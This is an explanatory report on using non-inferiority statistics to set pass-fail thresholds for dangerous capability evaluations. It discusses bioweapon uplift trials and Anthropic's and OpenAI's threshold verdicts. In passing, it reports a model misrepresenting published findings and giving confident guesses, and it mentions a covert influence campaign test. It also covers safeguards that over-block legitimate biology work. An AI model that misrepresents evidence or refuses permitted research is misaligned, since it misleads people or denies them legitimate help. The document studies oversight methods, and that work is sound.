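# Non-inferiority methods for setting pass-fail thresholds in dangerous capability evaluations

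## Dangerous capability evaluations and non-inferiority trials: the basics

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a critical computer network. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and some governments run their own. Several developers have also published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards become necessary. A developer usually hopes to conclude that its model is below the threshold, which is hard to establish. Seeing a model do something dangerous in a test settles the question, but a model that fails to do it, or that helps people only a little, may still be above the threshold.

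When an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, giving trial patients a placebo is often unethical, so the maker of a new drug compares it with the existing treatment. The maker has to show only that the new drug is not worse by more than an acceptable amount. Statisticians call that amount the margin and the experiment a non-inferiority trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had rules on interpreting these trials since 1985, and its current advice is in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

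### The kinds of evaluation

The simplest evaluation is a question benchmark, an exam for the model. Reflection AI gave its Beam model 107 written questions on practical virology, each with four to ten statements to judge. The model earned credit for a question only if it picked every correct statement and no wrong ones. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam scored 52% and human experts 21.1%. The exam leaves out openly hazardous material, and the company warns that the score does not measure how much better a person would do in a laboratory with Beam's help.

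Other evaluations have the model carry out a task itself on a computer. In one, Beam had to divide ten DNA sequences into fragments that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could later rejoin. A program checked the designs. Beam had three attempts at each sequence and passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed, or 82%. The other two attempts ran out of time, and Reflection AI excluded them; counting them as failures gives 23 of 30, or 77%. Beam also solved every sequence at least once, so its success rate per sequence was 100%. Evaluators therefore have to choose which success rate they mean before they can claim that it is below some level.

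Such tasks come closest to real harm in cybersecurity, where a whole operation can take place online. Causing biological harm still requires materials and laboratory work, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*.

An uplift trial measures uplift, which is the increase in people's success at a task when they have the model, compared with the tools they already had. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, and the group without it is the baseline arm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks. One group had leading language models and the internet, and the other had only the internet. Participants worked without help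 from other people on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

These methods can give very different impressions of models from the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This smaller study had 57 participants, ten of whom alternated between the two conditions instead of staying in one. The models alone often outperformed the novices using them. So a high exam score is weak evidence about what a novice can do in a laboratory, and a poor result from novices is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Partly for this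 reason, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend also running the model alone on the same tasks in every uplift trial.

Experts also probe models freely for dangerous answers, a practice called red teaming. It finds examples of what a model can do, but does not by itself give a rate to compare with a margin.

In this report, "uplift" always refers to changes in people's performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents several incompatible uses of the word, including one at OpenAI for changes in performance from one model version to the next, without human participants.

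### Null hypotheses, p-values, intervals and power

In a small hypothetical uplift trial, 50 people attempt a task with a model and 15 succeed (30%). Another 50 attempt it without the model and 10 succeed (20%). The observed uplift is 10 percentage points, but some of that could be luck, since a different 100 people would probably have produced a different figure.

The usual analysis starts with a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the data contradict it strongly enough. Here, the null hypothesis is that the model makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. Here it is about 0.25. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis and call the result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this result is not significant. The p-value of 0.25 is not the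 probability that the model is harmless, because it is calculated on the assumption that the model makes no difference.

A confidence interval is more informative. The 95% interval for the uplift in this trial runs from −7 to +27 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true uplift. Loosely, the interval holds the values compatible with the data, which here include both zero and an uplift of 25 points.

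Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Suppose the model raises success from 20% to 30%. A trial with 50 people in each group would produce a significant result only about one time in five. Reaching the common target of 80% power would take roughly 290 people in each group.

Hong and colleagues had the same difficulty in a real trial, and they acknowledge that low completion rates limited its statistical power. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

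### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

What a trial can conclude depends on where its confidence interval lies. Suppose that higher outcomes are better, as with cure rates, and take the difference as the new treatment minus the old. Write the margin as Δ. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses these definitions in its *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025):

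- Superiority: the whole 95% interval lies above zero.
- Non-inferiority: the whole interval lies above −Δ. It may include zero, or even lie entirely below it.
- Equivalence: the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

A non-inferiority comparison also changes the null hypothesis. In a superiority trial, the null hypothesis is that there is no difference between the treatments. In a non-inferiority trial, it is that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin. FDA guidance writes this as C − T ≥ M, where C is the effect of the existing drug (the control), T is the effect of the new drug and M is the margin. The maker succeeds only by producing data that contradict this hypothesis. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, remark that it looks backwards, because the statement that sounds like "nothing to report" is now what the trial must prove. This shifts the burden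 of proof, so a non-inferiority trial with too few participants fails to reject "unacceptably worse", rather than failing to reject "no difference" as a superiority trial would.

All of this treats success as good. In a dangerous capability evaluation success is bad, and the signs have to change, just as Schumi and Wittes note that they do in cancer trials where a smaller tumour is the better outcome. With uplift defined as the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it, the hypotheses become:

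- Null hypothesis: uplift ≥ M
- Alternative hypothesis: uplift < M

A model passes if the upper confidence bound, the largest uplift still compatible with the data, is below the margin. It fails if the whole interval is above the margin, and the result is inconclusive if the interval includes values on both sides. With a 95% interval, a model whose true uplift is exactly at the margin will pass about 2.5% of the time. Passing a model whose true uplift is at or above the margin is a false pass, and failing to pass one whose true uplift is below the margin is a false alarm.

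The table applies these rules to some invented intervals, with a margin of 15 percentage points.

| 95% interval for uplift (points) | Does it show any uplift? | Is uplift below the margin? | Equivalent within ±15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 to +27 | No | Inconclusive | Not shown |
| −3 to +5 | No | Pass | Yes |
| +6 to +14 | Yes | Pass | Yes |
| +17 to +31 | Yes | Fail | No |
| −24 to −8 | No, people do worse | Pass | Not shown |

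The first row is the small trial described earlier. The third row shows what the same success rates, 30% and 20%, would give with 1,000 people in each group. That model passes even though it clearly helps people, because the help is smaller than the margin. The FDA guidance gives a similar example of a drug that meets the non-inferiority standard but is demonstrably worse than the old one. A pass therefore shows only that any help is smaller than the margin. The result also depends heavily on the margin chosen. With a margin of 5 points the large trial would fail, and with 30 points even the small, uninformative trial would pass. This is why EMA statisticians insist on fixing the margin before anyone sees the data.

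As the last row shows, evaluators don't need to establish equivalence, because they don't have to rule out that a model makes would-be attackers worse at their task.

The closest medical model for a dangerous capability evaluation is what the EMA calls non-inferior safety, which means showing that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. The comparator may be another drug, a placebo or no treatment. In an AI evaluation, a baseline arm closely resembles the no-treatment group, and an earlier AI model the other drug.

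The FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials covers effectiveness and expressly makes no recommendations for evaluating safety. The EMA's draft guideline, which was open for public consultation until the end of May 2026, does cover a drug's risks. Much of the FDA's reasoning carries over to dangerous capability evaluations, but it was developed for a harder inference. A typical non-inferiority trial of effectiveness has no placebo arm, so the drug's maker must argue from older studies that the new drug would have beaten a placebo, whereas an uplift trial includes its baseline arm in the same experiment.

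### What "the model passed" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three claims.

One possible claim is that the model's success rate is below a fixed level, for example that it completes fewer than 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Testing this takes a one-sample test, because there is only one group of results and the level is a constant with no uncertainty of its own. Suppose a model completes 30% of 200 separate tasks. The 95% interval runs from about 24% to 36%, so the upper bound is below 40% and the model passes. The upper bound is used in the same way as before, but this is not a non-inferiority comparison in the strict sense, because there is no comparison group.

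However, a test against a fixed level can still be a comparison between two groups. If an evaluator set the level at the experts' 21.1% on the virology exam, the test would be one-sample only because the evaluator had chosen to ignore the uncertainty in that score, which would have been different with another panel of experts.

A second claim is that the model's uplift over existing tools is below a margin. This is a comparison in the strict sense, between people with the model and people without it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon and Nemesys Insights. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks with either the model or an ordinary search engine, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which tool had been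 used. In this study, uplift is material if the increase is statistically significant and of meaningful size. That is a test for superiority rather than non-inferiority, though the same groups could be used for either.

Uplift can be measured as a difference or a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio of success with the model to success without it, partly because it allows comparisons between tasks scored in different units. A rise from 20% to 30% is then an uplift of 1.5. However, a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a ratio of 5, though few people would consider them equally alarming. If nobody in the baseline arm succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning in its own right. The margin has to be on the same scale as the chosen measure.

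The remaining claim is that any increase in danger over a named earlier model is within a set margin. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such comparisons in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. For instance, a developer might check that a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one it has already judged safe to release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also uses this idea. Its signatories need not publish certain safety summaries for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

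Reflection AI makes a looser claim of this type when it rates Beam's risk as "Limited", meaning no material expansion of the threat landscape relative to comparable open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Beam scored 52% on the virology exam, and Kimi K3, one such model, scored 50.5%. A non-inferiority comparison would require defining "material" as a number and checking whether the upper confidence bound on the gap is below it.

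*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to writing structured arguments that a system is safe enough, likewise separates threshold-based arguments from comparative ones. Its worked example is an AI-assisted process for evaluating tenders. Over 200 synthetic cases, the gap in inconsistent decisions was 0.2% in favour of the AI-assisted process, and the guide concludes from this that the process is no worse than the human one. A non-inferiority trial would also require a margin and an upper bound on the gap that falls below that margin.

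Comparisons also need more data than one-sample tests, because both models' scores are uncertain. The interval for a model that completes 30% of 200 tasks extends about 6 points either way. If an earlier model also completes 30% of its own 200 tasks, the interval for the difference between the two scores extends about 9 points either way.

A model can pass on one of the three claims and fail on another. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial, large enough that sampling error hardly matters, 20% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, 38% with last year's model and 40% with the new one. The new model passes if the limit is a fixed success rate of 50%. It also passes if the limit is 5 points above last year's model. It fails if the limit is 15 points above the internet alone, because its uplift is 20 points.

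## How developers decide now whether a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI define most of their capability thresholds in words rather than as margins. Senior staff at each company weigh several kinds of evidence about a new model. When the evidence on biological weapons has been unclear, both companies have applied the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's biological tests are a useful example because the company set numerical limits for an uplift trial in 2025, then rewrote its policy in 2026 to rely less on fixed thresholds.

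### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 the company had to decide whether its new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, needed the third level, ASL-3, which adds protections against misuse and theft of the model. A model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

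Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for two models distinguishes rule-out evaluations, which aim to show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in evaluations, which aim to show that it has crossed one. Most of the company's evaluations were rule-out evaluations. On one set of virology tasks, a score under 50% ruled the capability out, a score over 80% ruled it in, and a score in between called for more testing. These outcomes resemble pass, fail and inconclusive, but they were based on the score alone, with no allowance for its uncertainty.

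The uplift trial tested planning rather than laboratory work. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In its threat analysis, Anthropic judged the risk acceptable if uplift was 2.8 times or less, and saw significant additional risk if uplift was 5 times or more, or if "raw uplift" was 0.8 or more.

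The internet-only group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13% and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. The uplift was 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

A rule based only on the observed ratio would have passed Opus 4, since 2.53 is below 2.8. Anthropic judged Opus 4's result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3, and decided that Sonnet 4 did not reach the threshold.

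The caution about Opus 4 was sensible because a trial of this size can establish little. Anthropic did not say what the ± figures represent, and the uncertainty in the uplift depends heavily on the answer. The table gives rough 95% intervals for the ratio under three readings, the first of which assumes nine people per group. These calculations are illustrative and are not Anthropic's.

| If the ± figure is | Opus 4 (observed 2.53) | Sonnet 4 (observed 1.70) |
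|---|---|---|
| the spread of individual scores (standard deviation) | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| half the width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| the typical error in a group's average (standard error) | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

With a margin of 2.8, the result for Opus 4 is inconclusive on every reading, and Sonnet 4 passes only on the first. The Sonnet 4 group also used an early version that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released. The trial alone may not have been enough to support Anthropic's verdict on Sonnet 4, though the company had other evidence, including red teaming in which Deloitte's specialists placed the model clearly below Opus 4.

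With this baseline, no result could have reached the upper limit, the level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan, the ratio of the two scores would have been only 4. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the scores instead, it could not have exceeded 0.75.

One internal team at Anthropic wrote up the evidence, another criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision without a formula. They released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that it had crossed the threshold, and Sonnet 4 with the lower level of safeguards. For Opus 4 they required evidence that the model was below the threshold, much as a non-inferiority trial requires evidence that a new treatment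 is not unacceptably worse than the existing one. But Anthropic did not state how far below 2.8 a result had to be to show this.

### Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, it wrote that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

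Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced much of the old structure. Williams and Freund describe the main changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not implement the required safeguards, and it promised a public report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. One of its reasons was that the old policy discouraged honest verdicts, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

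Non-inferiority testing reduces this problem. If a model counts as dangerous until evidence shows otherwise, a developer gains nothing by staying silent when the model crosses a threshold, but it still gains by choosing a generous margin or an easy test.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company states that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2:

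- CB-1 covers known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 covers new weapons. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

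The footnotes to CB-2 include figures that make the threat clearer, but they don't specify a test result that would place a model above or below the threshold. They say that the weapons could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, that the team might have millions of dollars, and that the "small number" of specialists might be hundreds. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

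Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an online analysis of the policy, reports that Anthropic called the change a clarification and applied its earlier arguments to the new wording without redoing the analyses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that the change was so minor. He objects that the new version considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways it might help someone develop a weapon. In a drug trial, a change like this between results would raise the question of whether the earlier results still count.

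### The Mythos verdicts

Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected users in April 2026, was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card, the company put less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall risk. A companion summary, *CB Threat Models*, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed".

Two months later Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for its earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both can be true under the wording of CB-2, because a model can significantly help such attackers without replacing a world-leading specialist.

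In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and it again applied the corresponding safeguards. It ran five main automated tests, three relevant to CB-1 and two to CB-2.

| Test | Anthropic's benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
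| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' safety screening | All 10 pathogens for "low concern" | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above it |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | A standard protein model | Above it |

The model made eight attempts at the RNA test and eight under each set of conditions in the virus-shell test. Anthropic plotted 95% intervals for the virology questions and the DNA test, but it compared the scores, not the interval bounds, with the benchmarks. It calls a result above a benchmark "notable" but doesn't treat it as decisive, and from the first three tests it concluded only that the model may cross CB-1. In 2025 it had treated a score above 80% on its long virology tasks as ruling the capability in.

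For CB-2, Anthropic relied mostly on people. Experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. The ratings may differ partly because the experts did not all work on the same scenario. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

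In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist who had a doctorate with a specialist in using language models. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from those of the generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure.

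A finding of no clear difference between generalists and specialists is worrying here, because CB-2 concerns whether a model lets other people do a specialist's work. To rule that out, evaluators would need to show that generalists with the model are still worse than specialists by some meaningful amount. Five teams are far too few to show this, because even if the two expert teams had come first and second, luck alone would produce that order one time in ten. Every team also had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, which suggests that the uplift was large, but this is only their opinion.

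Anthropic based its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2 on weaknesses that experts noticed. The model showed poor strategic judgement and rarely produced new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented published findings, and it gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic acknowledged that these faults may have been worse in the version its experts tested, which lacked the usual safety training, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. The company still applied the broader restrictions on biology research that it had introduced for Mythos 5.

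Anthropic did label one result in the same system card "inconclusive". On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic set the result aside because the targets were simulated people and because the test appeared to be saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Extra runs would not resolve this doubt about whether the test measures the right thing.

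The later verdicts followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks after Mythos 5.1, argued mainly that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of that model's disqualifying weaknesses. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Graders estimated that reproducing teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

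### OpenAI and the cost of precaution

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it releases a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to use.

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The definition gives no figure for how much help is meaningful, so evaluators have nothing to compare with a confidence interval. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the reasoning version met this definition, but treated it as High as a precaution. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) lists three models that OpenAI is "treating" as High in both biology and cybersecurity,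 but not in AI self-improvement.

In biology, then, both companies have in practice treated an unclear result as a failed test, at least at the lower threshold. This is a reasonable guard against false passes if the safeguards work, but safeguards block legitimate scientists as well as attackers. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the blocks on biology requests to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, by about 85% to reduce false positives. Anthropic continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

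Precaution also gives a developer less reason to find out what its model can do. Anthropic notes that when safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. It may also skip uplift trials for models that are not at the frontier. This saves effort, but if the safeguards later fail, nobody will have a good estimate of how much help the model gives.

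### Criticisms of the verdicts

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but he argues that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides on "vibes". He asks what sort of number would have triggered the threshold. If the graders had estimated 30 working days instead of 15, nobody outside the company could say whether the verdict would have changed. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully", like Reflection AI's "material", don't specify a number.

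A numerical threshold would not settle every dispute, though. Anthropic has one for automated AI research, which a model crosses if, among other things, it plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but Mowshowitz strongly disagrees. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since Anthropic counts only a sustained doubling in progress, not a doubling in researchers' productivity. But if they did, an estimate of 1.9 that could plausibly be as high as 3 would be inconclusive rather than a pass.

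Another criticism is that the CB-2 verdicts depend too much on a few experts. I would want Anthropic to keep the experts, because they catch mistakes that an automatic grader would miss, including convincing plans that would not work. But a handful of ratings that range from 0 to comparable with a specialist cannot support a precise conclusion. It would help to have more raters and to write down before the exercise which ratings count as crossing the threshold.

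Developers rely on experts this much partly because automated tests no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. Mythos 5.1 scored above Anthropic's benchmark on four of the five tests in the table. It scored below the benchmark only on the DNA test, and Anthropic doubts that scores on that test are a good guide to whether the designs would work. For AI research, the company has stopped running its automated tests on new models because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. Low scores on hard tests could once support a claim that a model was below a threshold, but now that models score high, developers need other evidence for that claim.

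The way the thresholds are defined also makes it easier to conclude that a model has not crossed them. CB-2 describes a complete process, from designing a weapon to deploying it, that no one can ethically test in full. A developer needs evidence about every step to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, so one missing or doubtful step is enough to conclude that it has not. Some critics therefore propose intermediate warning levels below CB-2, based on measures such as how long a task takes with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. The developer would commit in advance to adding particular safeguards at each level.

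This seems a good idea and suits non-inferiority methods, because a measurable quantity can have a margin and an upper confidence bound. Anthropic already collects suitable data, such as the estimate of 15 working days. Someone would still have to decide how much saved time is too much, and the warning levels would be only as good as the link between the measured step and real harm.

### Are binary thresholds the wrong tool?

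A more basic objection is that no threshold of this kind makes sense. Models improve gradually, and risk doesn't jump when uplift goes from 2.7 to 2.9. The risk also depends on how good the safeguards are, who can use the model and what attackers could get elsewhere. On this view, a developer should assess the overall risk, as Anthropic now tries to do in its risk reports, instead of asking whether a model has crossed a threshold.

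Much of this is right. A single cut-off is a poor summary of what is known about a model, and a report that describes the threats and safeguards together is more informative than a "pass".

The company still has to decide whether to release the model and whether to switch on each safeguard. It can choose among many safeguards and loosen them later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but each choice is a yes or a no. If no one has said beforehand what evidence would change the decision, the company can easily favour release, especially when it also wants to sell the product. In a related point about the new risk reports, Williams and Freund say that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

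Drug regulation also shows that a margin can be one factor among several in a decision. Regulators can turn down a drug that met its non-inferiority margin because they also consider its side effects, the quality of the trial and how serious the disease is. The margin is useful because the maker has to commit to it before seeing the data, and everyone can then check whether the trial met it.

AI developers could use margins in the same way, as one part of a larger argument. Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that some thresholds are too sensitive to publish, but a company could give these to an outside reviewer before testing starts. The "strong argument" that Anthropic now recommends also requires something like a margin, because a developer cannot show that catastrophic harm has not become "significantly more likely" without saying how large an increase would be significant.

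## From "no significant difference" to an upper bound on the difference

A trial may be too small to detect a dangerous amount of help from a model. So if people with the model do no better than people without it, or not significantly better, that result does not by itself show that the model is safe.

### Two studies from 2024

Early uplift studies ran into this problem. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams to plan biological attacks. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes 15 teams of three, all with internet access. In each of four scenarios, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. Outside evaluators scored the plans, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without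 chatbots. RAND concluded that existing language models "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The teams also varied enough that a moderate effect could easily have been hidden. Partway through, the researchers added a team with much more experience of language models, and its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. They took this as a sign that a team's make-up mattered more than access to a chatbot. As Walsh points out, the same differences in score might have been significant with many more participants.

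OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked through five research tasks on creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

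OpenAI ran a separate test for each task, measure and group. Running many tests makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With ten tests, for example, a p-value would have to be below 0.005. No difference met the stricter threshold, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

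The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction is for researchers who try out many unrelated ideas, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that a test on groups of 25 cannot prove there is no effect. On one task, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the score OpenAI had chosen as a level of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it.

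Marcus is right about the correction. It makes researchers less likely to report an effect that isn't real, but in a safety test that also means fewer warnings. However, even a significant result would have shown only that GPT-4 helped by more than zero, not whether 0.88 points was too much. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. It also wrote that common statistical methods guard against false positives, although false negatives may be far more harmful here.

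### Reversing the null hypothesis

In an ordinary significance test, the null hypothesis is "no difference", and the test fails to reject it when the evidence is weak. Few participants, inconsistent graders and tasks that almost nobody completes all weaken the evidence, so they make a study more likely to end with the reassuring result of "no significant difference".

When the null hypothesis is that uplift is at least the margin, a model does not pass on weak evidence. The upper confidence bound is roughly the observed uplift plus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. A small or noisy trial has a large standard error, which can push the upper bound above the margin.

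The table shows how the two approaches treat two models in an invented trial where 20% of people succeed without a model and the margin is 15 points. The dangerous model raises success to 35%, exactly at the margin, and the other makes no difference. The percentages in the table are approximate.

| People per group | Dangerous model: "no significant difference" | Dangerous model: pass | Harmless model: pass |
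|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 50 | 60% | 2.5% | 47% |
| 200 | 7% | 2.5% | 96% |

With 20 people per group, an evaluator who treated "no significant difference" as a pass would clear the dangerous model four times out of five. With the null hypothesis reversed, the dangerous model rarely passes, whatever the trial's size, but in a small trial the harmless model usually doesn't pass either. A developer that wants a pass therefore has a reason to pay for a larger trial, and a later section covers how large it needs to be.

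Reversing the null hypothesis does not protect against every kind of bad study. If participants barely use the model, the measured uplift will be close to zero however dangerous the model is, and a dangerous model will pass a large trial with high statistical confidence.

Uplift is statistically significant if the lower end of the interval is above zero, whereas a model passes if the upper end is below the margin, so we can infer little about one result from the other.

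The difference between a fail and an inconclusive result also matters, even though a cautious developer would add safeguards after either. More data could turn an inconclusive result into a pass. After a fail, more data will probably confirm that the model gives too much help, so the developer would do better to spend the money on safeguards.

Some AI safety researchers already recommend part of this approach. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that after a non-significant result, researchers should test whether the effect lies within bounds they set in advance, instead of writing that there was "no significant difference". They propose an equivalence test, which checks both a lower and an upper bound, though a safety decision needs only the upper one.

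### The Active Site trial

The most useful real example is the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which compared novices with and without AI models. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use.

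The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues declared it a superiority trial, so they mainly tested whether people with the models did better. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with the models would finish, which would give 90% power with about 75 people per group. Outside experts and experienced forecasters also expected a large effect, with 12% finishing in the internet group and 27% in the group with the models. Only nine people finished, four with the models and five without. The ratio of the success rate with the models to the rate without them was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

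The researchers calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the number who succeed divided by the number who fail). Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. Even if the models had tripled the odds, the result would have been non-significant about a quarter of the time.

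Other results suggest the models did help a little. People with access to them had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, counting a warm-up task and a final measurement task outside the core sequence. More of them also reached almost every intermediate step. They successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average.

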